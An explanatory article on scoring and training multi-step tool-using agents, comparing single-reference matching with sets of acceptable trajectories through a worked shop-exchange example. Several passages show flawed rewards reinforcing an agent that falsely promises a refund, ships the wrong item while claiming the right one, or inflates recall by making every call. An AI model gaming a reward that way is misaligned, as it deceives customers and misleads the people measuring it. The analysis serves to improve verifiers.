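# Scoring multi-step AI agents against a set of acceptable trajectories instead of one reference path

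## How a multi-step agent is scored and trained

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, using other software along the way. For example, an agent that handles returns for a shop has to find the customer's record, look up the order, change it and tell the customer what it did, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A person or program then has to decide whether the whole run was correct. A common method is to compare each run with one recorded solution. Because correct runs of the same task can differ widely, an alternative is to check whether a run belongs to a set of acceptable ones. The choice of method affects test results, and it matters more when the score is also used to train the agent.

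### What a run consists of

The agent acts in an environment, which consists of the databases, programs and people (real or simulated) that it can affect or hear from. The environment state is the condition of all these at one moment. For a shop, it includes which orders exist, what they contain and what is in stock. The agent normally can't see the state directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents with the shop's database hidden from both the agent and the simulated customer. The agent can read or change the database only through tools.

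A tool call is a structured request to a tool, with a tool name and arguments, for example `get_order(order_id="J1042")`. The agent then receives an observation, such as the order record or an error message. If the agent writes to the customer instead of calling a tool, the observation is the customer's reply. In τ-bench each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same database always returns the same result. The customer is less predictable because it is played by a language model, which words the request differently from one attempt to the next. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into messages to the user, calls that only read, and calls that change the database. Calls that change the database are riskier than reads because a mistake can leave someone with the wrong order, rather than just wasting a moment.

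A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, write it as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the opening observation (here, the customer's request), $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what comes back. Some definitions also keep the reasoning that the model writes between its actions, as *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) does.

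A verifier judges a finished run, and the reward is its verdict expressed as a number, very often 1 or 0. The verifier can be a short program, a language model or a person. τ-bench uses a program that compares the final database with the one the task's author expected and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to mark runs against written criteria. Under their definition, a verifier can check either the final environment state or the full trajectory, and the two checks can give different results. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a booking agent that says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

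### Two uses of one score

Evaluation measures how good an agent is without changing it. Developers run the agent on a collection of tasks, several times each because its output varies, and report a success rate. The rate can be much lower if the agent must succeed on every attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four, whose chance of getting three attempts in a row right is 0.75³, or about 42%. Yao and colleagues named this stricter measure pass^k, the probability that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended τ-bench to banking. The best agent tested solved 25.52% of the tasks on a single attempt, and none got above 13.40% when all four attempts had to succeed.

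When a score is used in training, it changes the agent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and derived the reward from the benchmark's own scoring program. The success rate on validation runs rose from about 0.25 to about 0.44 during training. This is weak evidence that the method works, because it comes from one preliminary training run and the researchers estimated the values by eye from screenshots of a dashboard. The run does show how easily a test can become a training signal. Because the same program also scored the validation runs, a systematic mistake in it could have shaped the agent's behavior without lowering the measured success rate.

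A faulty verifier does more lasting damage in training than in evaluation. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where, among other faults, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the bugs were fixed, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. The model had not changed, so rerunning the test was enough to correct the score. If that grader had supplied the rewards for a training run, the model would have learned from each wrong rejection, and fixing the grader afterwards would not have undone that learning.

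### Group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Much current agent training builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for agents. An earlier method, PPO, typically needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average over a group of attempts as the expectation. One round goes like this:

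1. Take one task and let the current model attempt it $G$ times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and Chen and colleagues used 64 runs per agent task.
2. Score each run with the verifier, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute each run's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Update the model so that runs with a positive advantage become more likely and runs with a negative advantage become less likely. Then sample again from the updated model.

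In symbols, following Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the advantage of run $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Suppose one run in a group of four earns a 1 and the other three earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful run gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If three of the four succeed instead, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. In general, when a share $p$ of the runs earn a 1, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer result gets the larger advantage in absolute value.

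With rewards of 1 and 0, a run that earned a 1 can never have a negative advantage, and a run that earned a 0 can never have a positive one. The verdict fixes the direction of the push and the rest of the group fixes its size. There is one exception. If every run in the group earns the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, whether the runs all succeeded or all failed. (The denominator is then zero as well, and Cheng and colleagues add a small constant to it so that the division still works.)

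The update itself works on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one after another. The probability of a whole run is a product of two sorts of factor: how likely the model was to write each of its tokens, and how likely the environment was to respond as it did. Only the model's own factors depend on its parameters, so the update pushes on what the agent wrote and leaves the tool results alone. For each of the agent's tokens, let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. Training increases the average of

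$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. For a run with a positive advantage, there is nothing more to gain from a token once its probability has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$, and for a run with a negative advantage there is nothing more to gain once it has fallen by that fraction. This limits how hard one batch of runs can pull on the model. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

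*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that all the tokens the agent wrote in a run share the same advantage, so the basic method can't identify which step earned the reward. If a successful run contains a pointless lookup, the update makes that lookup more likely along with everything else in the run. If the verifier gives a run 0, the update makes its good steps less likely along with its bad ones. But because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the updates to a step that every run takes in the same way roughly cancel, and most of the change comes from where the runs differ. Some newer methods assign credit more finely. GiGPO finds environment states that several runs reached and compares what followed from the different actions taken there, which works only when states recur within the group. It still starts from the verifier's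 rewards.

### The jacket task

A small example lets us compare scoring methods on the same runs. A customer has received a blue jacket and wants a green one in the same size and at the same price. A support agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, the stock and the shop's exchange policy, make the exchange, and reply.

The task is a simplified version of the retail tasks in τ-bench, where the agent must also start by finding the customer's record, either by email address or by name and zip code. In one of Yao and colleagues' transcripts, the customer declines to give an email address and the agent uses the name and zip code. The shop allows an exchange only for a delivered order and only within the same type of product. Yao and colleagues put these rules in the agent's instructions, so the agent has them from the start. In the jacket task, the agent has to look the policy up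 and can skip that step. This feature comes from Shi and colleagues, whose agents look policies up in a collection of roughly 700 documents.

The customer's first message contains a name, a zip code, an email address, the order number and clear consent to the exchange. In τ-bench, the agent has to list the details and wait for a yes before it changes anything, but here the customer consents at the start to keep the example short. The shop requires the agent to read the order, the stock and the policy, in any sequence, before it makes the exchange. According to the shop's records, the order has arrived, green jackets are in stock and the policy permits the swap. Neither side owes money.

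There are six runs of this task, A to F. Run A is the reference trajectory, the one correct solution the shop has on file.

| Run | Identifies the customer by | Reads, in sequence | Exchanges blue for | Tells the customer | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | email | order, stock, policy | green | a green jacket is coming | yes |
| B | name | policy, stock, order | green | a green jacket is coming | yes |
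| C | email | order, stock | green | a green jacket is coming | no |
| D | email | order, stock, policy | black | a green jacket is coming | no |
| E | email | order, stock, policy | green | a green jacket and a refund are coming | no |
| F | email | order, stock, policy, then order, stock, order and policy again | green | a green jacket is coming | yes |

The labels in the last column come from checking each run against the shop's rules before any scorer has marked it. The acceptable set for the task contains runs A, B and F, and many others that nobody has written down.

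D and E are the easy ones to reject. In D the agent calls the same tools in the same order as in A, but it puts the wrong item number in the exchange and then tells the customer the right colour, so the customer will discover the mistake only when a black jacket arrives. In E every call matches A, but in its reply the agent promises a refund that the customer isn't owed and that no tool call has made.

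C is more debatable, since the customer gets the right jacket and a true answer. It should still be kept out of the set, because the agent changed an order without knowing whether it was allowed to. The policy happened to allow this change, but the same behaviour would break the rules on any order the policy excludes.

F counts as a correct way of doing the task, if a clumsy one. The agent makes nine tool calls where five would do, which wastes time and computing power, but it breaks no rule, changes nothing it shouldn't and tells the customer the truth.

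## Why one task has many correct action sequences

Runs A, B and F all get the customer a green jacket and a true answer within the shop's rules, but no two have the same list of tool calls. Some differences come from choices the task leaves open, and others from events nobody could have planned for, such as a failed call.

### Where correct runs differ

Run A reads the order, the stock and the policy, and run B reads them in reverse. None of the lookups needs another's result, so their order doesn't matter. *Prefix Executability* (2026) lists what a tool call needs to work: the tool is available, the arguments have the right form, any preconditions hold at that moment, and any earlier result it refers to already exists. Two steps can swap places when neither affects what the other needs.

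Run B also finds the customer by name and zip code, while run A uses the email address, and both calls return the same record. Two weather services can be interchangeable in the same way, as can the old and new versions of a search function. *CIPO* (2026) instructs its LLM judge (a language model that scores runs) to accept any tool that does the same job and to ignore version suffixes and capitalization in tool names.

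Different arguments to the same tool can also achieve the same result. An agent looking for a customer's latest order can ask for the last five orders or the last twenty. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a `limit` argument like this as one reason valid runs are often not unique. But a scorer can't ignore arguments altogether, because it would miss the wrong item number in run D.

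Run F is long because it includes extra read-only calls. These calls are sometimes useful: an agent that checks the stock again just before the exchange will notice if another customer has bought the last green jacket since the first check.

An agent that recovers from an error takes steps that don't appear in a reference solution recorded when everything worked. If it mistypes the zip code and the search finds nobody, it has to search again. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists changed interfaces, incompatible versions, timeouts and rate limits among the ordinary causes of tool failure, and gives an agent credit for switching to another tool or finding a way around the broken one. When a write such as an exchange times out, the agent can't tell whether it went through, so it should read the order again before retrying.

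Finally, agents can follow different strategies. To find out what a customer spent last month, one agent adds up the individual orders and another requests a monthly statement. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses this variety to produce training data, generating several candidate runs for one goal and one verifier, with different tools, actions or questions to the user. If the request is vague, correct runs can even end in different states. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer whose instructions don't name a payment method may choose a different one on each attempt. They rewrote their tasks until each had only one possible final database, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities.

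### Counting the orders

The jacket task fixes only part of the order of its steps. The agent must identify the customer before the three lookups and finish all three before the exchange. These constraints form a partial order, which means that no step has to come before itself, and that if $x$ must come before $y$ and $y$ before $z$, then $x$ must come before $z$. Some pairs of steps, such as the stock and policy lookups, can go in either order. A sequence that contains every step once and respects all the constraints is called a linear extension of the partial order, so the number of correct orders is the number of linear extensions.

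If $n$ steps can run in any order, there are $n!$ possible orders. The three lookups can therefore run in $3! = 6$ orders, and there are two ways to identify the customer, so the jacket task has $2 \times 3! = 12$ correct sequences without repeated calls. Runs A and B are two of them. A task with five independent lookups before a write has $5! = 120$ correct sequences, or $120 \times 2^5 = 3{,}840$ if each lookup can use either of two interchangeable tools.

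Constraints bring the number down, but often not by enough to make a list practical. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and each booking takes three steps that must follow one another (search, check the price, book). The two bookings don't affect each other, so the agent can alternate between them as it likes. Choosing which three of the six positions hold the flight steps settles the whole sequence, which gives

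$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

orders. Two chains of ten steps have 184,756. Agents that can make two calls at once have further options, which is how Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, get five valid paths for a four-tool task with only three one-at-a-time orders.

In the jacket task, the ordering constraints come from technical needs and from the shop's rule. The exchange call can't work without item numbers from the order and the stock list. It needs nothing from the policy, so the policy lookup has to come before the exchange only because of the shop's rule. If the agent still had to identify the customer first but only technical needs counted after that, the policy lookup could also come after the exchange, and there would be 16 sequences instead of 12. A program that only checks whether each call can run would accept all 16, including the four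 that break the shop's rule.

### Why the set has no upper limit

All of these counts assume that the agent makes each call once. An acceptable run of the jacket task stays acceptable if the agent adds another stock lookup before the exchange, because the shop has no rule against repeated reads. The agent can add any number of lookups this way, so the set of acceptable runs is infinite. Recoveries have the same effect, since an agent may run into any number of timeouts before the service responds.

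A cap on the number of steps makes the set finite without making it small. If the agent makes $n$ lookups before the exchange and each of the three kinds occurs at least once, the number of possible sequences is

$$3^n - 3 \cdot 2^n + 3$$

This is the number of all sequences of $n$ lookups minus those that miss at least one kind. For $n = 3$, it gives the 6 orders from before. Run F has seven lookups, and for $n = 7$ there are 1,806 sequences, or 3,612 with the two ways of identifying the customer. Kim and colleagues found other valid solutions to requests in a benchmark that records one solution per request, and concluded that writing them all down would be too expensive.

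### How much of this variety agents show

Agents seem to vary their action sequences only a little when they repeat a task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tool names across the ten runs of a task. Even the hard tasks averaged only about three calls, which left little to rearrange. Longer tasks and the larger groups of runs used in training would probably show more variety, but that is a guess.

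Some of the varied action sequences were incorrect. Yagubyan split the model-task combinations in half by how similar their tool sequences were from run to run. The more consistent half succeeded in 90.2% of runs and the less consistent half in 61.2%. Differences in tool arguments were not significantly related to success, and many were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a case-insensitive search.

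Yagubyan's results aren't enough to conclude that unusual tool sequences are usually wrong. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it called all the tools considered necessary for the task, so a valid route through a different tool could have counted as a failure. Vague tasks also produced less consistent tool sequences, and vagueness may itself cause failures. Still, a scorer that accepted every change of tool would accept many bad runs.

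### Two earlier fields with the same problem

Researchers who trained programs to analyse sentences faced this problem more than a decade ago. A dependency parser works out which word each word in a sentence depends on and builds the resulting tree through a series of small operations, keeping unfinished words on a stack. In "He wrote her a letter", once the parser has linked "her" to "wrote", it can either remove "her" from the stack at once or deal with "a" first. Both sequences produce the same tree, but the standard training program, called a static oracle, derived only one sequence from each tree. For this sentence, it always dealt with "a" first.

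Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, replaced it with an oracle that accepts every operation that does no damage. Let $L(G)$ be the number of links in the correct tree that are missing from a tree $G$. The cost of an operation $t$ in a parser position $c$ is

$$\min_{G \text{ reachable after } t} L(G) \;-\; \min_{G \text{ reachable from } c} L(G)$$

An operation passes if the parser can still reach the best available tree afterward, so both ways of handling "her" pass. This definition also works after a mistake has put the correct tree out of reach. In one example, the parser wrongly sets "her" aside without linking it. Following the static oracle from there produces a tree with three missing links, while the best available tree is missing only one.

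Accepting alternative sequences did little by itself. On a standard set of newspaper sentences, it raised the share of words with the right link and label from 87.69% with the static oracle to 87.83%. The share rose to 88.72% when the parser also followed some of its own mistakes during training and learned how to continue from them. Across ten languages, accepting alternatives alone raised the score for five and lowered it for five. One possible reason is that the static oracle always chooses among the correct sequences by the same rule, which a parser can learn, whereas the order of steps in a recorded agent run may follow no rule.

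Program writing is a closer parallel, because the result comes from running the program, much as an agent's result comes from its actions. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a model to write programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down markers. The model received a few pairs of before-and-after grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. In their illustration, program A tells the robot four times to put down a marker, move and turn left. Program B repeats the same three commands for as long as there is no marker in the robot's cell. On the example grid, both programs move the robot around a small square and stop after four repetitions. If A is the reference, ordinary training penalizes the model for writing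 B. Bunel and colleagues call the existence of such alternatives "program aliasing".

Bunel and colleagues compared a model trained only to reproduce reference programs with models that they trained further by rewarding any program that handled all the examples. The first model's top choice was correct on 71.91% of the test tasks and identical to the reference on 39.94%. The best of the other models solved more tasks (77.12%) but matched the reference less often (32.17%). Changing the reward wasn't enough by itself, since the plainest form of reinforcement learning scored only 68.39%. The better versions drew their candidates from the programs to which the model gave the highest probability. The team also couldn't get high performance without first training on the reference programs. Some of the models' top-ranked programs, like run F, were copies of one solution with pointless moves added,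 such as a left turn followed by a right turn.

Programs A and B are equivalent only on grids like the one in the example. If the second square already holds a marker, B stops after one round but A continues.

### Where equivalence ends

Run C has the same weakness as program B, since it comes out right only when the policy happens to allow the exchange. If the agent in run C reads the policy after the exchange and finds that the exchange was allowed, the run contains the same calls as run A and ends with the same database and reply. It is still unacceptable, because the agent couldn't have taken the policy into account when it acted. Yao and colleagues' retail shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so an agent that read the policy too late couldn't correct a mistake.

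In τ-bench, the agent doesn't have to look up the policy, so run C would break no rule about reading it. Requiring the agent to read the policy first is also a fairly weak safeguard. It ensures that the agent could have known the policy, but an agent could read the policy, ignore it, and still produce a run identical to A.

A wrong write that the agent later reverses is harder to judge. Suppose a shop lets agents cancel exchanges, and the agent orders a black jacket by mistake, cancels it, and orders a green one. The order may end up exactly as in run A, but the shop may already have emailed the customer about a black jacket or turned away someone else who wanted it. Those effects are part of the environment even if the order record doesn't show them. If the mistake was only in an unsent draft, correcting it leaves no such effects and is no worse than retyping a zip code.

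Rejecting every run with a reversed write has a drawback too. Once the agent has ordered the wrong jacket, cancelling is the best thing it can do, and Goldberg and Nivre's measure would penalize the original mistake but not the cancellation. A single verdict on the whole run gives an agent that fixed its mistake the same 0 as one that left it.

Even a read can do harm when records are private. In run F the agent rereads information it needed for the task. If it also opened another customer's file for no reason, the database would be unchanged, but the agent would have seen that customer's address and might repeat it in a reply. Yet if two customers share a name, the agent may have to open both files to compare zip codes, and the shop could reasonably allow the same call. Whether a difference between two runs matters therefore depends on the task's rules as well as the runs' final states.

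## Scoring against one reference trajectory

The simplest way to score a new run of the jacket task is to compare its tool calls with those of run A, the reference. But two lists of calls can match in several ways, and a scorer will miss different mistakes depending on which kind of match it checks for.

### Ways to compare two lists of calls

Let the reference contain the calls $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and the new run the calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Two calls match if they use the same tool with the same arguments. Five common rules differ in how they treat order and extra calls:

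| Rule | A run passes if | Jacket runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $n = m$ and $c_i = r_i$ at every position | A, E |
| In order, with gaps | all of $r_1, \dots, r_m$ appear in that order, with any other calls in between | A, E, F |
| Unordered | it makes the same calls the same number of times, in any order | A, E |
| Superset | it makes every reference call, and possibly others | A, E, F |
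| Subset | it makes no call that the reference lacks | A, C, E |

LangChain, which publishes software for building and testing agents, offers all of these except matching in order with gaps. The table counts repeated calls separately. If a scorer instead checks only which distinct calls occur, F also passes the unordered and subset rules.

Strict matching accepts only one of the twelve correct sequences that have no repeated calls, and it rejects every run with a reread or a retry. In-order matching with gaps allows extra calls but still requires A's sequence. After an email search, there are 1,806 correct ways to make seven lookups, and 939 of them include the order, stock and policy lookups in that sequence, with or without other lookups in between, so this rule accepts about half, including F. It also accepts a run in which the agent makes A's five calls and then opens a stranger's file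 or exchanges a second item.

Unordered matching accepts only the six of the twelve correct sequences that start with the email search. It rejects runs with rereads but accepts a run in which the agent checks the policy after the exchange. Superset matching allows extra calls in any order, so it accepts both the call involving the stranger's file and the late policy check.

Subset matching accepts C because C's four calls all appear in A's list. It also accepts a run with no calls. LangChain recommends this mode for catching unnecessary calls, and it can do that, but it doesn't check whether the agent finished the task.

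B fails all five rules because its agent searched by name. E passes them all because none checks the content of the reply. LangChain's strict mode requires the messages to come in the same order but lets their content differ. Comparing only the tool names is worse because D then passes every rule too. LangChain lets developers set how arguments are compared for each tool, so a scorer could ignore a `limit` argument and still check an item number.

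Precision and recall give a number instead of a verdict. If $k$ calls in the run pair off with calls in the reference, each used once, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{k}{m}$$

A run passes the superset rule when its recall is 1, the subset rule when its precision is 1, and the unordered rule when both are 1. Runs B and D each have one call that A lacks, so both get 0.8 for precision and 0.8 for recall, and no cutoff can accept the valid run and reject the wrong one. The harmonic mean, the usual way to combine precision and recall, is 0.89 for C, 0.80 for B and D, and 0.71 for F, so F ranks last even though it is correct.

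### Strict matching as a training reward

Researchers have used reward schemes across this range of strictness. *MATCH* (2026) lists three recent schemes: Tool-N1 gives 1 or 0, ToolRL adds up partial credit, and Tool-Zero changes the strictness of the partial credit during training.

*SpaceTools* (2025), which trains models to use tools for spatial reasoning, uses a strict version of this scoring as a baseline. The researchers collected runs from Claude and cut each run of $T$ turns into $T$ exercises. In exercise $i$, the model receives the conversation up to turn $i$ and has to produce the next step. A tool call scores 1.0 only if its format is right and its tool name and arguments exactly match the recorded ones. Training this way saves compute because no tool has to run.

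In the jacket task, the exercise after the email search would accept only the order lookup. The stock and policy lookups would each score 0, though either is just as good at that point. The model also always continues from the reference's history rather than its own. Parsers trained with a static oracle had the same limitation, and Goldberg and Nivre got most of their improvement from removing it.

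Strict matching can also score whole runs. If runs A to F form one group, A and E earn 1 and the other four earn 0. The average reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so A and E get an advantage of +1.41 and the others get −0.71. Training discourages the valid run B as much as run D, which sends the customer the wrong jacket, and reinforces the false promise in E as much as the true reply in A.

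Adding up the advantages for each choice shows what the model learns from the group. The five runs with an email search add up to +0.71 and the one with a name search to −0.71, so the model learns to prefer one of two equivalent calls. That does little harm unless a later customer won't give an email address. The replies are more worrying. The promise of a refund gets +1.41, while the true reply adds up to −1.41. Apart from A, the true reply appears only in runs that strict matching rejects or in D, where it isn't true. These sums are rough, because the model writes each reply after a different history. But after the history that A and E share, the update strengthens both replies equally, and the reward never penalizes the promise of a refund.

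### Partial credit for similar calls

A strict reward also gives the model nothing to learn from when no run in the group matches. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, addressed this by giving credit for each part of a call. Like *SpaceTools*, they cut recorded runs into single steps, but a step can contain several calls. Let $G$ be the set of reference calls for the step and $P$ the model's calls. The scorer pairs the calls in whichever way gives the highest total, and adds up three parts:

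- Tool names: the number of tool names that $G$ and $P$ share, divided by the number that appear in either. This gives $r_{\text{name}}$, between 0 and 1.
- Argument names: the same ratio for the argument names of each reference call and its partner, added up over the reference calls. This gives $r_{\text{param}}$, at most $|G|$.
- Argument values: one point for every argument of a reference call whose value the partner reproduces. This gives $r_{\text{value}}$.

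The highest possible total is $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{g \in G} |\text{keys}(g)|$, where $\text{keys}(g)$ is the set of argument names in call $g$. The scorer then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A format reward adds 1 if the model's reasoning, calls and reply appear in the required fields and order, and 0 otherwise. The final reward therefore lies between −3 and 4.

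Suppose the exchange call takes three arguments: the order number, the old item and the new item. The agent in run D gets the tool name, all the argument names and two of the three values right. It scores 4 points out of 5, so $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1.8, and correct formatting raises the reward to 2.8. The agent in run B starts with a name search where the reference has an email search. The two calls share no tool name, argument name or value, so the reward is −3 + 1 = −2.

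Those two numbers aren't compared directly, because each exercise has its own group of responses. Qian and colleagues sampled four responses per exercise. If three of the four order a green jacket and one orders a black one, the response that orders the black one gets an advantage of −1.73. If three search by email and one by name, the name search also gets −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between losing 1.2 points and losing 6, so when a group contains only two distinct scores, partial credit has the same effect as a strict 1 or 0. Partial credit makes a difference when a group contains several degrees of error, or when no response is fully right, since the closest one can still earn a positive advantage.

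Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples and report an average improvement of 17% over the untrained models and 15% over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded responses. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tool-use tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.97% to 58.38%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it to 36.53%. Llama-3.2-3B doubled its score to 44.10%, but supervised fine-tuning did as well. The models also improved at answering questions with a web search tool, where only the final answer was scored, with Qwen2.5-3B rising from 52.0% to 60.0%. Training with a reward based on reference calls can therefore improve performance on a test that has no reference calls.

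The results are much weaker for longer interactions. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, which are the closest to the jacket task, the 7B model reached 18.12%, and the three smaller models stayed below 4%. (In a training comparison that the section on outcome-only scoring describes, a model trained with this reward fell to 0% on tasks of five and six steps.)

Qian and colleagues also tried stricter versions of their reward. When a response had to reproduce the whole set of calls to earn any credit for correctness, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.72%, compared with 46.20% with partial credit, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.95%, compared with 44.10%. The difference for Qwen2.5-3B was under two points. The 1.5B model changed most in recognising when none of the available tools applies, scoring 12.24% with the strict version and 56.44% with partial credit. On multi-turn tasks, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better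 with the strict version. Partial credit seems to help models learn to make calls, but these results are weak evidence that it helps them with long tasks.

### Similarity to a human solution

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) compared texts instead of calls. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to repair software, using problem reports from public projects and the patch (the set of code edits) a developer had written for each. A badly formatted response received a reward of −1. Any other response received a reward from 0 to 1, equal to the similarity between its patch and the developer's, computed with Python's `SequenceMatcher`. Running each project's code would have been a more direct check, but many real projects are expensive to run or come without a working environment.

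The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people. It got that result by generating 500 candidate patches per problem and selecting one, so a simpler comparison is more informative about the reward. When Wei and colleagues gave each model the relevant files and took a single patch per problem, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the problems and a model with supervised fine-tuning fixed 29.6%. The original model fixed 5.4%, largely because it rarely got the format right. SWE-bench runs tests on the patch and ignores its wording, so training with the similarity reward had made the model better at writing patches that work.

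Wei and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the developer's patch and 0 otherwise. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and it repaired fewer problems than the copy rewarded for similarity. Exact matches are rare because the same problem can be patched in many ways. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity may also keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

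The same score can compare lists of calls. `SequenceMatcher` finds the longest block that two sequences share, then looks for more shared blocks on either side of it. The score is twice the number of matched elements divided by the combined length. Run D has A's first four calls in order and then a different exchange, so it scores 8/10 = 0.8. B makes the lookups in reverse order, so only one lookup and the exchange can match, and it scores 4/10 = 0.4. C scores 0.89 and F scores 0.71. All three unacceptable runs therefore score higher than both B and F.

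### Coverage with a call budget

A looser reward can allow for different orders and some extra calls while still using one reference. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, built one from five parts and used it to train agents on 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a shop. The main part is coverage:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} m(g) \cdot o(g)$$

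Here $m(g)$ is 1 if the run contains a call with the same tool name and argument names as reference step $g$, and $o(g)$ is 1 if every step that $g$ depends on comes earlier in the run. A language model determines the dependencies beforehand by checking every pair of tools. The score amounts to recall with a partial order, so reversing the lookups does not lower B's score.

Pure recall never penalizes extra calls, so an agent can raise its score by trying everything. Abdelaziz and colleagues counter this with a call budget. If the reference has $n_{\text{gt}}$ calls, the budget is $B = n_{\text{gt}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{gt}} \rceil$, and a run with $n$ calls gets a penalty of

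$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ n - B)}{B}$$

The jacket task's five calls give a budget of eight, so F exceeds it by only one. The other parts are validity (whether each call is correctly formed and runs without error), the share of the run's calls whose tool name appears in the reference, and the share of argument values that match in the paired calls. The weights are 0.5 for coverage and validity, 0.15 for efficiency, 0.2 for tool names and 0.1 for argument values.

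The next table scores the six runs with this reward, strict matching, and sequence similarity, with each run's advantage in parentheses. The scores assume that all the calls run without error, the exchange takes three arguments, and the dependencies include only technical needs.

| Run | Acceptable? | Strict matching | Sequence similarity | Coverage with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+0.97) | 1.300 (+0.76) |
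| B | yes | 0 (−0.71) | 0.40 (−1.94) | 1.160 (−1.74) |
| C | no | 0 (−0.71) | 0.89 (+0.43) | 1.200 (−1.02) |
| D | no | 0 (−0.71) | 0.80 (0.00) | 1.293 (+0.64) |
| E | no | 1 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+0.97) | 1.300 (+0.76) |
| F | yes | 0 (−0.71) | 0.71 (−0.42) | 1.291 (+0.59) |

Coverage with a budget gives F a high score, unlike the other two scores. But it ranks D above both F and B, and D's advantage is now positive, so training would make the wrong exchange more likely. D has one wrong value out of three, in one call out of five, and with a weight of 0.1 on argument values, this lowers its score by less than 0.007. F loses slightly more for its ninth call, and B loses 0.14, all for the name search. A heavier weight on argument values would lower D's score, but Abdelaziz and colleagues saw no similar gains when they made that weight much larger or much smaller.

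Their reward did improve agents. On τ²-bench, all four models they trained gained between 3.5 and 6.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the scores of three of them, one by 14.3 points. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, the gains from their reward ranged from 0.1 points for Granite-4.1-8B to 10.2 for Qwen3-4B.

To see which parts of the reward mattered, they retrained Qwen3-4B, changing one part at a time. The table shows the difference in points between each variant and the full reward. T-Eval, a third benchmark, tests skills such as planning and choosing tools separately.

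| Change to the reward | Berkeley multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| No coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| No efficiency penalty | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| No tool-name share | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
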